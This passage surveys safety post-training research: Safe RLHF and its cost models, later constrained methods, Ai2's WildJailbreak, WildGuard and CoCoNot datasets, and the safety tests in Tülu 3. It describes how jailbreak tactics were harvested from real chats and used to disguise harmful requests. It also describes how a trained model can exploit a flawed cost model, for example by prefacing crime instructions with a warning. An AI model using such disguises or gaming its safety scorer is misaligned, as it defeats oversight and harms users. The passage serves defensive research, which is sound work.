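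The rule multiplies by $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ changes slowly once it is low. An average cost of 0.5 raises a $\lambda$ of 1 by about 5%, but a $\lambda$ of 0.01 by only 0.05%. If a long run of safe answers drives $\lambda$ down and the model then starts to write harmful ones, the penalty takes a while to return.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B and ran the process three times, which produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, the current model wrote three to six different answers to each prompt, annotators labelled and ranked them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before training the language model. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

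The first round's safety prompts came mainly from public datasets. By the second round, the model responded safely to most of them, so further training on them would have improved it little. Researchers therefore attacked the latest model themselves and added prompts that exposed weaknesses the original data didn't cover. They held out a tenth of the prompts from each attack phase for testing.

Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the test prompts harmful, against 2.45% for Beaver-v3. Human raters and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results to Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Human raters put Beaver-v3 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, that means they would prefer Beaver-v3's answer about 89% and 80% of the time. GPT-4 put it 245 points ahead for helpfulness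 and 268 for harmlessness.

The improvement is too large to be due to chance, but the ratings are not fully independent, because the group's own annotators supplied the harm rates and the instructions for GPT-4's harmlessness ratings list the group's harm categories. The results show that Beaver-v3 follows Peking University's definition of harm far better than Alpaca-7B does. A different definition could give a harm rate other than 2.45%.

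Dai and colleagues also trained a model in the conventional way, with one overall preference label per pair. It became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Annotators agreed less often on the single label (61.65%) than on helpfulness (69.00%) or safety (66.53%).

To test whether adjusting the weight on cost during training helps, the Safe RLHF paper compares its method with models trained on $R-\nu C$ at seven fixed weights $\nu$: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 5 and above came at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below at the expense of harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the answers from Safe RLHF to be better.

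In theory, a fixed weight could do just as well. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under fairly mild conditions, the best model for the constrained problem is also the best model for one particular fixed weight. The seven weights may have missed it, or changing the weight during training may help the model reach the best solution. Either way, Safe RLHF spares the developer a search for the right fixed weight, which would take a full training run per guess.

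### What Peking University released

Dai and colleagues released the data and training code from all three rounds, and their paper lists the settings for each. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* lists the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and says it was last updated in November 2025. The dataset's licence is stricter, so a company can build on the code but would need its own labels.

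The group released its scoring models on Hugging Face under the name PKU-Alignment. The cost models include *beaver-7b-v1.0-cost* from the first round, *beaver-7b-v2.0-cost* from the second, and *beaver-7b-unified-cost*, which the group trained on a balanced mixture of data from all three rounds. The group also released matching reward models and finished Beaver models.

With the cost model, outsiders can look up what training penalised, and find answers that it penalised by mistake.

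*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of cautious answers that the Safe RLHF cost model rated unsafe. In one, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the answer is to call a locksmith. In another, someone asks for sensitive information from government databases, and the answer is a refusal on the grounds that social engineering is "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues think the cost model reacts to alarming words without accounting for how the answer uses them.

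They also blame the comparisons in the loss. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, they argue, so the comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero just because another answer is even safer. This doesn't fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which adds both labels to every comparison and so has 20 label terms for those five answers. If the safe answer with the highest cost is above zero, each of its label terms pushes the cost down with more than half of the term's maximum force, while a comparison with a safer answer pushes it up with less than half, so the overall effect is to lower the cost. Sensitivity to keywords is the better explanation, although a handful of examples can't show how common the problem is. On the group's own test data, the unified cost model got 85.83% of the safety labels right.

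### Using the released models as ground truth

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often score new methods with the Peking University models. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, used the first-round reward and cost models both to train their method, RePO, and to test it. They also evaluated it with GPT-4. The table gives the share of answers rated safe in each evaluation. SACPO, another method in the comparison, uses DPO.

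| Model | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B after Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B after SACPO | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B after RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% |

The two judges scored responses to different prompts, so GPT-4's lower figures don't prove that the cost model is lenient. Their rankings are more informative. The cost model rates Safe RLHF as clearly safer than SACPO, while GPT-4 rates SACPO as safer. Safe RLHF trains a model to lower the scores of a cost model from this same family, whereas SACPO learns from preference pairs without a cost model. We would expect this reversal if the cost model gave better scores to methods trained on its own kind of score. But both judges produced the same ranking when Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, so the reversal only hints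 at such a bias.

A cost model can overstate how well a method works if it is used for both training and evaluation, because training exploits its mistakes. Suppose it assigns a low cost to any answer that opens with a warning, even if instructions for a crime follow. Reinforcement learning will tend to teach the language model to open with a warning, because this lowers the cost without lowering the reward. When the same cost model scores the results, every such answer counts as a success.

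Evaluating with a second cost model helps only partly if that model was trained on labels from the same annotators. The two models may make different random mistakes, but both reflect the same labelling guide, including its more surprising rules. A method trained on labels from that guide will score well with any judge trained on those labels, while a method based on a more sensible definition of harm would lose points.

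LARA, an inference-time alignment method proposed by Chittepu and colleagues, is a test of this second kind. It leaves the language model unchanged, generates several answers, and picks the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$, using a $\lambda$ chosen beforehand on a small set of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues trained LARA's scoring models on BeaverTails, then tested the chosen answers with Peking University's unified models, which they call "gold". A higher $\lambda$ made the answers less harmful according to the gold models, but made almost no difference according to GPT-4o-mini.

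Chittepu and colleagues think that GPT-4o-mini is the worse judge. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the gold models, so it seems to blend the two into one impression of quality. That explanation is plausible, but the gold models and LARA's scoring models also learned from labels made under the same rules, which would produce the same disagreement. Independent human raters could settle the question. Both judges agreed that Safe RLHF offered the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of the methods tested, so that result is easier to trust.

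### When an average hides harmful answers

The main technical objection to Safe RLHF is that it limits only the average cost, so safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Peng and colleagues give an example in which a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which is within a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation".

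A stricter limit of −3 would catch this case, but not one with costs of −12 and 5. The multiplier $\lambda$ makes the problem worse because it falls once the average is under the limit, which reduces the pressure on the remaining harmful answers. Peng and colleagues trained a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average cost didn't make it any safer.

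RePO replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging. The costs in the example become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so a very safe answer can't offset an unsafe one. The penalty weight on harm can only rise, up to a cap. The best evidence for RePO comes from Llama 3.2 3B, because Peng and colleagues trained all the versions of that model themselves, whereas for Alpaca-7B they downloaded the finished Safe RLHF and SACPO models. GPT-4 judged 68.60% of the RePO version's answers safe, compared with 45.91% for the Safe RLHF version.

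Several later methods still limit the average cost but change other parts of the procedure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses measurement error, since a developer estimates the average cost from a sample that may understate it. Its method, HC-RLHF, adds a margin for that error during training, then tests the finished model on held-out prompts. If the model fails, the method returns no model. In 30 trials at a permitted failure rate of 10%, it never returned a model that broke the limit. But the margin shrinks as the sample grows, so with enough data the costs of −10 and 5 would still pass.

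Chittepu and colleagues also left the label term out of HC-RLHF's cost model. Without it, the model learns only from comparisons, which don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale. A guarantee that the average cost is below zero is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be in Safe RLHF.

Pandit and colleagues replace the changing weight on cost with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit. The method resembles RePO, but it averages the costs before ignoring negative values rather than after. In the example, the average is −2.5, so there is no penalty. They acknowledge that their method enforces safety only on average, and argue that a limit on the single worst answer would make training brittle.

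A compromise is to limit the cost of the most harmful answers. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of a chosen worst share of answers, such as the most harmful tenth. If nine answers have a cost of −10 and one has a cost of 5, the ordinary average is −8.5, but the CVaR for the worst tenth is 5. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that applies the same idea to reward by maximising the average reward of only the lowest-reward answers.

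*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, a method that compares the costs of the trained model's answers with those of the model it started from. RAD sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest and compares them position by position. The developer decides how much each position counts, and can put all the weight on the most harmful answers. The comparison adds up the improvements at positions where the trained model is better and ignores the positions where it is worse. With equal weights, large gains on mild answers could therefore hide worse results on the most harmful ones. The formal guarantee assumes that this doesn't happen, and Chittepu and colleagues report that it usually doesn't by the end of training.

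In an experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, the CVaR version of RAD had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost on its most harmful answers, which is the intended trade-off. It also scored lower on helpfulness. The cost model used in training rated 97% of its answers safe, against 93% for Safe RLHF. The gap nearly closed when GPT-4o-mini judged answers to prompts from the separate HarmBench benchmark. RAD's answer was less harmful 28.6% of the time, Safe RLHF's was less harmful 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. The results varied by about seven points between training runs, so the CVaR version has no clear advantage. A version that gives gradually more weight to more harmful answers did better, with 28.0% wins and 19.9% losses.

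Two later methods save memory by doing without separate reward and cost models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) keeps Safe RLHF's limit on average cost but trains two models instead of three. It trains one model with DPO on the helpfulness pairs, then uses that model's probabilities in place of a reward model while training the final model on the harmlessness pairs. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts each training step when the two goals conflict. Neither method gives outsiders a separate cost model to test. With Du and colleagues' method, an outsider would have to work out the implied costs from the probabilities of both trained models.

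Stricter limits also have a drawback, because they depend more on the cost model rating each answer correctly. If it wrongly rates a good refusal unsafe, Safe RLHF averages that score with many others, whereas RePO penalizes the refusal however safe the other answers are. The error also helps to raise RePO's penalty weight, which never decreases. These penalties could teach a model to avoid sensible warnings or give emptier refusals. Peng and colleagues found that RePO made answers slightly more helpful overall according to the released reward model, but a test such as XSTest would be needed to show whether the model had also become too cautious.

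## Ai2's datasets of harmful, benign and adversarial prompts

Most questions in the Peking University datasets are undisguised harmful requests. In 2024 Ai2 released three datasets that cover a wider range of requests. WildJailbreak is for training models to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, and to answer harmless requests that resemble them. WildGuardMix is for training a guard model to judge prompts and responses. CoCoNot covers requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out, often for reasons unrelated to harm. Ai2 later used all three in its post-training recipes.

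### Collecting disguised requests

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, usually by disguising what it asks for. *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Ai2 and its university partners collected jailbreaks from two public sets of real chatbot conversations. The researchers kept about 16,850 prompts that an automatic filter had linked to harmful content and that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 then described the tactics in each prompt, producing about 105,000 descriptions, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters.

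The researchers made new adversarial prompts by giving a language model a plain request and several of these tactics, and having it rewrite the request. For harmful requests, two classifiers discarded rewrites that had gone off topic or lost their harmful intent. Language models wrote the prompts in the dataset, although the tactics came from real users.

### Four kinds of training example

WildJailbreak has about 262,000 prompts, each with one response to imitate. A prompt is either direct or adversarial, and either harmful or benign.

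| Kind | Number | Who wrote the prompts | Response to imitate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 | Refusal by GPT-3.5 | A request for a list of undercover agents |
| Direct, benign | 50,050 | GPT-4 | Helpful answer by GPT-3.5 | How to avoid bacteria in raw sushi |
| Adversarial, harmful | 82,728 | GPT-4 and Mixtral, from the direct harmful prompts | The refusal for the direct version | A request for a patient's therapy notes, presented as medical research |
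| Adversarial, benign | 78,706 | GPT-4 and Mixtral, from the direct benign prompts | Helpful answer by GPT-3.5 | A question about bias against left-handed people, wrapped in code words and invented rules |

Jiang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to write refusals that warn the user and suggest a better course of action. These refusals are much better examples to train on than the confused replies in Anthropic's harmless data. Reusing a refusal for the disguised version of the same prompt also teaches a model to respond to the underlying request.

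The benign examples are meant to stop a model from refusing prompts because of their style. The phrase "you are a", which often opens a role-play, appears 15,371 times in the adversarial harmful prompts. If it appeared only there, a model could learn to refuse any prompt that assigned it a role. It also appears 17,159 times in the adversarial benign prompts, so the model has to use other features to tell harmful prompts from benign ones.

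### Removing one kind of example at a time

Jiang and colleagues tested the design with ablations, in which they removed part of the training data and retrained the model. They started from the Llama 2 7B base model and the data for Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3. Some responses in that data began with a refusal and then complied, so the researchers removed every example that contained a refusal phrase, which left about 300,000 general examples. They then added up to 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, 50,000 of each kind.

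The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful prompt and how often it refused a benign one. The direct harmful prompts come from the standard part of HarmBench, the direct benign ones from XSTest, and the adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak's test set.

| Training data | Harmful answers, direct | Harmful answers, adversarial | Refusals of benign prompts, direct | Refusals of benign prompts, adversarial |
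|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Tülu 2 data | 20.8% | 60.4% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Tülu 2 data without refusals | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Adding all four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Adding direct only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Adding adversarial only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Adding harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |

Direct examples alone barely protect the model against disguised requests, and adversarial examples alone leave it answering a fifth of the direct ones. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference. In a smaller series, Jiang and colleagues added either 60,000 direct or 60,000 adversarial examples to half of the general data. The model trained on direct examples gave harmful answers to 0.6% of direct prompts and 57.0% of adversarial ones, while the model trained on adversarial examples gave them to 15.7% and 2.8%. An even mixture of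 the same size kept both rates low, at 2.5% and 2.3%.

The last row of the table shows why benign lookalikes are useful. A model trained on the harmful examples without the lookalikes refused more than half of the harmless prompts written in an adversarial style. The effect on XSTest's direct prompts was much smaller, with 10.0% refused instead of 8.8%, a difference of three prompts out of 250. This is likely because the general training data already contains many ordinary questions with helpful answers, but few harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

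A developer who tested this model only on HarmBench and XSTest would have missed the problem. The ablation also lets outsiders attribute the problem to the missing benign examples, which are the main difference between this model and the one trained on all four kinds.

### How much safety data a model needs

The smaller series also varied the amount of safety data, with all four kinds in equal parts. "Do Anything Now" is a family of human-written jailbreak templates, so these prompts test the model against attacks that the WildJailbreak procedure didn't generate.

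| Safety examples added | Harmful answers, direct | Harmful answers, adversarial | Harmful answers, "Do Anything Now" | Refusals of benign adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 72.5% | 74.7% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 6.9% | 9.5% | 33.7% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% | 3.6% |
| 60,000 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 14.3% | 3.2% |

The first 2,000 examples bring most of the improvement on direct requests. They also make the model refuse more harmless adversarial prompts, though adding more data partly reverses this. More data helps most against the human-written templates, where the model trained on 2,000 examples still fails a third of the time.

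The template results are also the better guide to how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks. Jiang and colleagues built their own adversarial test set with the same procedure and pool of tactics as the training data, so the 2% failure rate there mainly shows that the model has learned to recognise this style of prompt. The direct score is limited too, because it leaves out two parts of HarmBench. Across the whole benchmark, the model trained on all 200,000 examples gave harmful answers 9.1% of the time, and 20% of the time on requests for copyrighted text.

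Jiang and colleagues report little loss of general ability, and most of their scores support this. Adding all 200,000 examples to the full general data raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 49.5 to 49.7, and the conversation score on MT-Bench from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 45.0 to 42.4, and in the smaller series it fell from 43.1 with no safety data to 40.8 with 60,000 examples. Scores went up and down between neighbouring amounts of safety data, so these drops may be chance, but a small loss of reasoning ability is possible and worth checking with repeated runs.

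### Why older safety data did worse

The researchers also trained models on the preferred responses from older public datasets. Adding Safe RLHF data to the general data raised the rate of harmful answers to direct prompts from 59.1% to 77.4%. Anthropic's HH-RLHF lowered it to 45.3%, but refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 8.4% to 14.0%.

Jiang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the use of preference data for SFT, which trains a model to imitate the preferred response even when both options were bad. Audits by Kumar and colleagues and by Chehbouni and colleagues support this explanation, since they found many poor responses marked as chosen. The comparison shows that these datasets work poorly for SFT, but it doesn't test them in preference training, which their creators designed them for.

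### Guard models and WildGuardMix

A developer can also leave the model as it is and add a guard model, which can block harmful prompts before they reach the assistant or replace the assistant's harmful responses with a refusal. Researchers also use guard models to filter training data and to score other models on safety tests.

Many guard models detect only harm, which isn't enough to measure over-refusal. If someone asks how to kill a Python process, the correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless. Dziri (2024), in *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit*, gives this as a main reason for building WildGuard, which identifies whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

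WildGuard's training data is the larger part of WildGuardMix. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes four sources for this data: synthetic direct prompts, synthetic adversarial prompts, real chat logs and prompts people wrote for earlier safety datasets. The table lists one group of synthetic examples separately because its responses are unusual.

| Source | Prompts alone | Prompts with a response |
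|---|---|---|
| Synthetic direct prompts | 13,537 | 17,986 |
| Synthetic adversarial prompts | 22,700 | 17,656 |
| Synthetic examples with responses that are hard to classify | 1,167 | 2,334 |
| Real chat logs | 1,888 | 0 |
| Prompts written by annotators | 9,491 | 0 |
| Total | 48,783 | 37,976 |

The training set has 86,759 items. GPT-4 wrote the harmful direct prompts from a list of specific topics in 13 categories of harm, and the WildTeaming procedure supplied the adversarial versions. For the main synthetic pairs, a group of models including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B wrote both a refusal and a compliant response to each prompt, so the guard model can't learn that harmful prompts always get refusals.

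In an error analysis, Rao and colleagues found that an early version of the classifier made mistakes on responses that gave a warning and then helped anyway. To create the hard-to-classify responses, they had GPT-4 write more of this kind, along with matching refusals.

GPT-4 also checked the labels of the synthetic responses. On a sample of 500 items, it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92% of labels for prompt harm, 95% for refusal and 82% for response harm. Training on the response harm labels therefore requires the most caution.

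OpenAI's moderation tool labelled the prompts from chat logs, but it scored an F1 of only 12.1 out of 100 at detecting harmful prompts on Ai2's own test set. A score that low means the tool missed most of the harmful prompts, so some of the 944 chat-log prompts labelled benign are probably harmful. Those 944 prompts make up only about 1% of the training data, and someone with the dataset could easily relabel them.

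### Testing WildGuard

Three human annotators judged each prompt and response in the test set, and the majority decided the label. The researchers then reread the cases where GPT-4's label differed. Ai2 gives the size of the test set as 5,299 items, which is the total number of labels for the three questions and about three times the number of exchanges.

The table gives F1 scores on this test set, which fall with both missed cases and false alarms.

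| Classifier | Prompt harm, direct | Prompt harm, adversarial | Response harm | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.6 | 46.1 | 66.5 | not trained for this |
| MD-Judge | not trained for this | not trained for this | 76.8 | not trained for this |
| GPT-4 | 93.4 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 92.4 |
| WildGuard | 91.7 | 85.5 | 75.4 | 88.6 |

WildGuard outperforms the other open models most clearly on adversarial prompts and refusals. A simple search for refusal phrases, the method Chehbouni and colleagues used in their audit, scored 66.3 on refusals.

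Some of WildGuard's lead may come from learning Ai2's definition of harm. BeaverDam, a classifier that Peking University trained on its own BeaverTails dataset, beat WildGuard 89.9 to 84.4 on responses from BeaverTails but lost 63.4 to 75.4 on responses from Ai2's test set.

Rao and colleagues also tested WildGuard as a filter for a version of Tülu 2, using WildJailbreak's adversarial test prompts. The share of harmful prompts that the system answered fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of benign prompts rose from zero to 0.4%. With Llama Guard 2 as the filter, the system still answered 53.1% of the harmful prompts. WildGuard had an advantage because its adversarial training prompts were generated by the same procedure as the test prompts. Training Tülu 2 on WildJailbreak without a filter lowered the share of harmful prompts answered to 2.3%, and combining that training with the WildGuard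 filter lowered it to 0.7%.

WildGuard is built on Mistral 7B, but versions trained on six base models all scored between 88.2 and 89.5 for prompt harm, which suggests that the data matters more than the base model. Training takes about five hours on four GPUs, so a university group could correct some labels, retrain the model and measure the effect.

### CoCoNot and requests that aren't harmful

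A good assistant sometimes shouldn't do what a user asks even though the request is harmless. Brahman, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built CoCoNot for such cases and describe it in *The Art of Saying No*. As well as unsafe requests, it covers four categories:

- **Incomplete requests** lack necessary information or rest on a false assumption, such as a question about the year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize.
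- **Unsupported requests** need an ability the model doesn't have, as when someone asks a text-only model to listen to a recording.
- **Indeterminate requests** have no settled answer, because nobody knows it or because it is a matter of opinion.
- **Humanizing requests** treat the model as a person, for example by asking what it ate for breakfast.

For most of these requests, the model should correct the assumption, ask for the missing detail, explain its limits or present several views rather than flatly refuse. On about 1,000 test prompts, Brahman and colleagues found that even GPT-4 wrongly complied with as many as 30% of the requests in some categories.

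Training on such examples can make a model refuse too often. A model that has learned to say it can't see photographs might also decline to describe the Mona Lisa, which it knows about from text. CoCoNot therefore includes a contrast set of similar requests that the model should fulfil. In the researchers' experiments, finetuning all of a model's weights on the noncompliance examples led to over-refusal and weaker general ability. Low-rank adapters, which train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged, gave a better balance between noncompliance and general ability.

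CoCoNot and WildGuardMix define compliance differently. Correcting a false assumption counts as noncompliance in CoCoNot, but in WildGuardMix a response that points out that a fictional character has no social security number counts as compliance. If a developer trains a model on CoCoNot and measures refusals with WildGuard, the refusal rate won't include some of the behaviour the model learned from CoCoNot.

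### Access and replication

Dziri announced the release of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, along with code, the WildGuard model, and 7B and 13B assistants trained on WildJailbreak. Both research teams planned to make access to their datasets subject to terms of use. Jiang and colleagues planned to give WildJailbreak only to researchers with a valid reason for needing it.

The models are easier to get. According to Ai2's *Model Card for WildGuard*, access is automatic once a user gives a name, affiliation, location, email address and intended use, and accepts Ai2's guidelines. Ai2's *Model Card for llama2-7b-WildJailbreak* describes the same automatic approval. Both models carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but the WildGuard form also includes an agreement to use the model for research. A company wanting to put WildGuard in a product would have to ask Ai2 which condition applies.

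These terms require a replicator to complete some paperwork and use a named account. With the dataset, a researcher can retrain the assistant and repeat the ablations, although the ablated models aren't on Dziri's list of released artifacts and would need training from scratch. A larger obstacle than the terms is that much of the work relied on closed models. Regenerating the dataset would require the same versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which only OpenAI can provide. GPT-4 also judged the XSTest refusals, so reproducing those rates has the same problem. A replicator could use WildGuard as the judge instead, but would then have to rescore the original 7B model too, because its published rates are based on GPT-4's judgments.

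## Safety training in Tülu 3

In November 2024, Ai2 combined WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot in Tülu 3, a recipe that turns Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. In their launch post, Lambert and colleagues call it "the first fully open recipe for frontier model post-training". Ai2 had already published the data and code for the simpler Tülu 2, so the claim to be first depends on the word "frontier". The new recipe could compete with a large company's. According to Ai2's model card, *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B*, the finished 8B model averages 64.8 across Ai2's twelve tests, against 62.2 for Meta's own assistant of the same size.

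The release covers only post-training. Meta requires users to request access to the base models' weights. It hasn't disclosed the models' training data, as the European Open Source AI Index's *Tülu* entry notes, so outsiders can't tell how many refusals from the web Llama 3.1 was trained on before Ai2 began.

Ai2 added a 405B model in January 2025. A month later, it released Tülu 3.1, a new 8B version that uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm in the last training stage, according to the hosting company Featherless's page *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B*. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has since replaced Tülu 3 as Ai2's main recipe.

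### Safety examples in the training data

The SFT mixture has 939,344 prompts, each with a response for the model to imitate. CoCoNot supplies 10,983 of them, WildJailbreak 50,000 and WildGuardMix 50,000, so safety prompts make up about 12% of the mixture, compared with two-fifths in Ai2's largest WildJailbreak experiment. Most of the other prompts cover mathematics, programming, general conversation and languages other than English.

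Ai2 kept existing responses written by people or leading models and used GPT-4o to replace those written by weaker models. It replaced responses in WildGuardMix because many came from small models such as Mistral 7B, and Tülu 3 would have learned to imitate their flaws.

Outsiders can repeat the SFT stage by training on the published GPT-4o responses, but they can't regenerate those responses, because OpenAI never released the model's weights and has since retired it. Anyone adding a new category of harm must use a different teacher, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the new prompts from that of the new teacher's style. According to Lambert and colleagues, closed labs also face a legal obstacle, because GPT-4's terms of service prohibit them from training on its output.

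Safety prompts make up a slightly larger share of the preference data, roughly 15% of 425,145 prompts. That total covers more than one mixture. Ai2's *tulu 3 datasets* collection page has separate preference mixtures for the 8B and 70B models, so a researcher studying one model would need to count the pairs in that model's mixture.

Ai2 made the pairs by having several models answer each prompt, including an SFT version of Tülu 3 for part of the data. GPT-4o then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen response, and a lower-rated one became the rejected response. None of the four ratings measures harmlessness, so GPT-4o may still mark down a dangerous answer, but the criteria don't require it to. An answer that skillfully complies with a disguised harmful request could score higher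 than a refusal on both helpfulness and instruction-following.

Tülu 3 also changes the DPO loss. With $\rho(y)$ again standing for the ratio between the trained model's probability for a response and the reference model's, and $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the response, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\rho(y_w)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\rho(y_l)\right)\right]$$

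Dividing by length matters for refusals because they tend to be short. Suppose the chosen response is a refusal of 40 tokens and the rejected response is a harmful plan of 400 tokens. Training has raised the log-probability of each refusal token by 0.05 and lowered that of each plan token by 0.01. Under ordinary DPO the margin is 2 + 4 = 6, and two-thirds of it comes from the plan. With the division, the margin is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, and five-sixths of it comes from the refusal. The length-normalized loss gives more weight to the wording of the refusal. It also does this on a harmless prompt whose rejected response is a short refusal, but there training makes the refusal less likely.

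### The six safety tests

The safety score is the plain average of six tests, and higher is better.

- **HarmBench** consists mostly of undisguised harmful requests.
- **Do Anything Now** puts HarmBench requests inside jailbreak templates that people wrote.
- **JailbreakTrigger** applies 13 kinds of jailbreak to harmful requests.
- **WildGuardTest** is the test portion of WildGuardMix.
- **WildJailbreakTest** is the test portion of WildJailbreak.
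- **XSTest** mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 harmless ones that look risky.

Ai2's guard model WildGuard judged the responses. On XSTest, a model gets credit for refusing unsafe prompts and answering harmless ones. A model that always refuses would be right on 44% of the prompts, and one that always complies on 56%. A model therefore can't earn a perfect average by refusing everything, but XSTest accounts for only a sixth of the average, which mainly measures resistance to harmful requests. If the other five tests counted only harmful prompts, a model that refused everything could still score about 90.

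Published test prompts tend to end up in training data. For instance, users paste well-known jailbreak templates into public chatbots, and the conversations are later included in chat datasets. Lambert and colleagues searched for such overlap by comparing 8-grams, which are runs of eight consecutive tokens. A token in a test prompt counts as matched if it belongs to an 8-gram that also appears in a training prompt. If a single training prompt matches more than half of the test prompt's tokens, the two prompts count as overlapping.

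If a test prompt has 20 tokens, a training prompt that shares a run of 12 matches 60% of it, which counts as overlap. A shared run of nine matches only 45%, which is too little to count. Two separate shared runs of seven match nothing because neither contains an 8-gram, so a close paraphrase can pass the overlap check.

Ai2 treated a training dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the prompts in any one test. For tests it used while building the recipe, Ai2 removed the whole dataset if the model did about as well without it, and otherwise removed only the matching prompts. WildChat, the set of real chatbot conversations, lost the 5.4% of its GPT-4 portion mentioned earlier, and NuminaMath-TIR, a mathematics dataset, lost about 11%. Ai2 also removed matching prompts from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix.

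The search addresses memorised test prompts, but a model can also do well on WildJailbreak's test prompts without having seen them, because they share the style of its training prompts.

### Training without the safety data

To find out what the safety data contributes, Lambert and colleagues removed all three sources from the SFT mixture and trained the 8B model again.

| Test | With safety data | Without safety data |
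|---|---|---|
| Safety average | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 29.3 | 29.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 61.3 | 59.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 84.5 |
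| HumanEval+ (programming, stricter checks) | 81.4 | 79.6 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 12.4 | 12.4 |

Without the safety data, the safety average falls by 18.4 points, which is very unlikely to be chance, while no other score moves by more than 1.9. The other eleven tests average 57.1 with the safety data and 56.5 without it, so if the data has any effect on them, it probably helps slightly. This gap could easily be chance, because there was only one run of each version.

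Without dedicated safety data, the model still scores 74.7, close to the 75.2 that Meta's finished Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores on the same six tests. This is partly because the rest of the mixture includes thousands of real conversations in which GPT-4 refused users' requests. XSTest also gives credit for answering harmless prompts, which a model without safety training does readily.

Ai2 published the model from this experiment as *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-no-safety-data*, so anyone who doubts the six tests can run different ones on both models without retraining. Because Ai2 removed all three datasets together, comparing the models doesn't show which one caused the difference. An outsider could investigate this by removing only CoCoNot or only WildJailbreak and retraining, since the released mixture records where each example came from.

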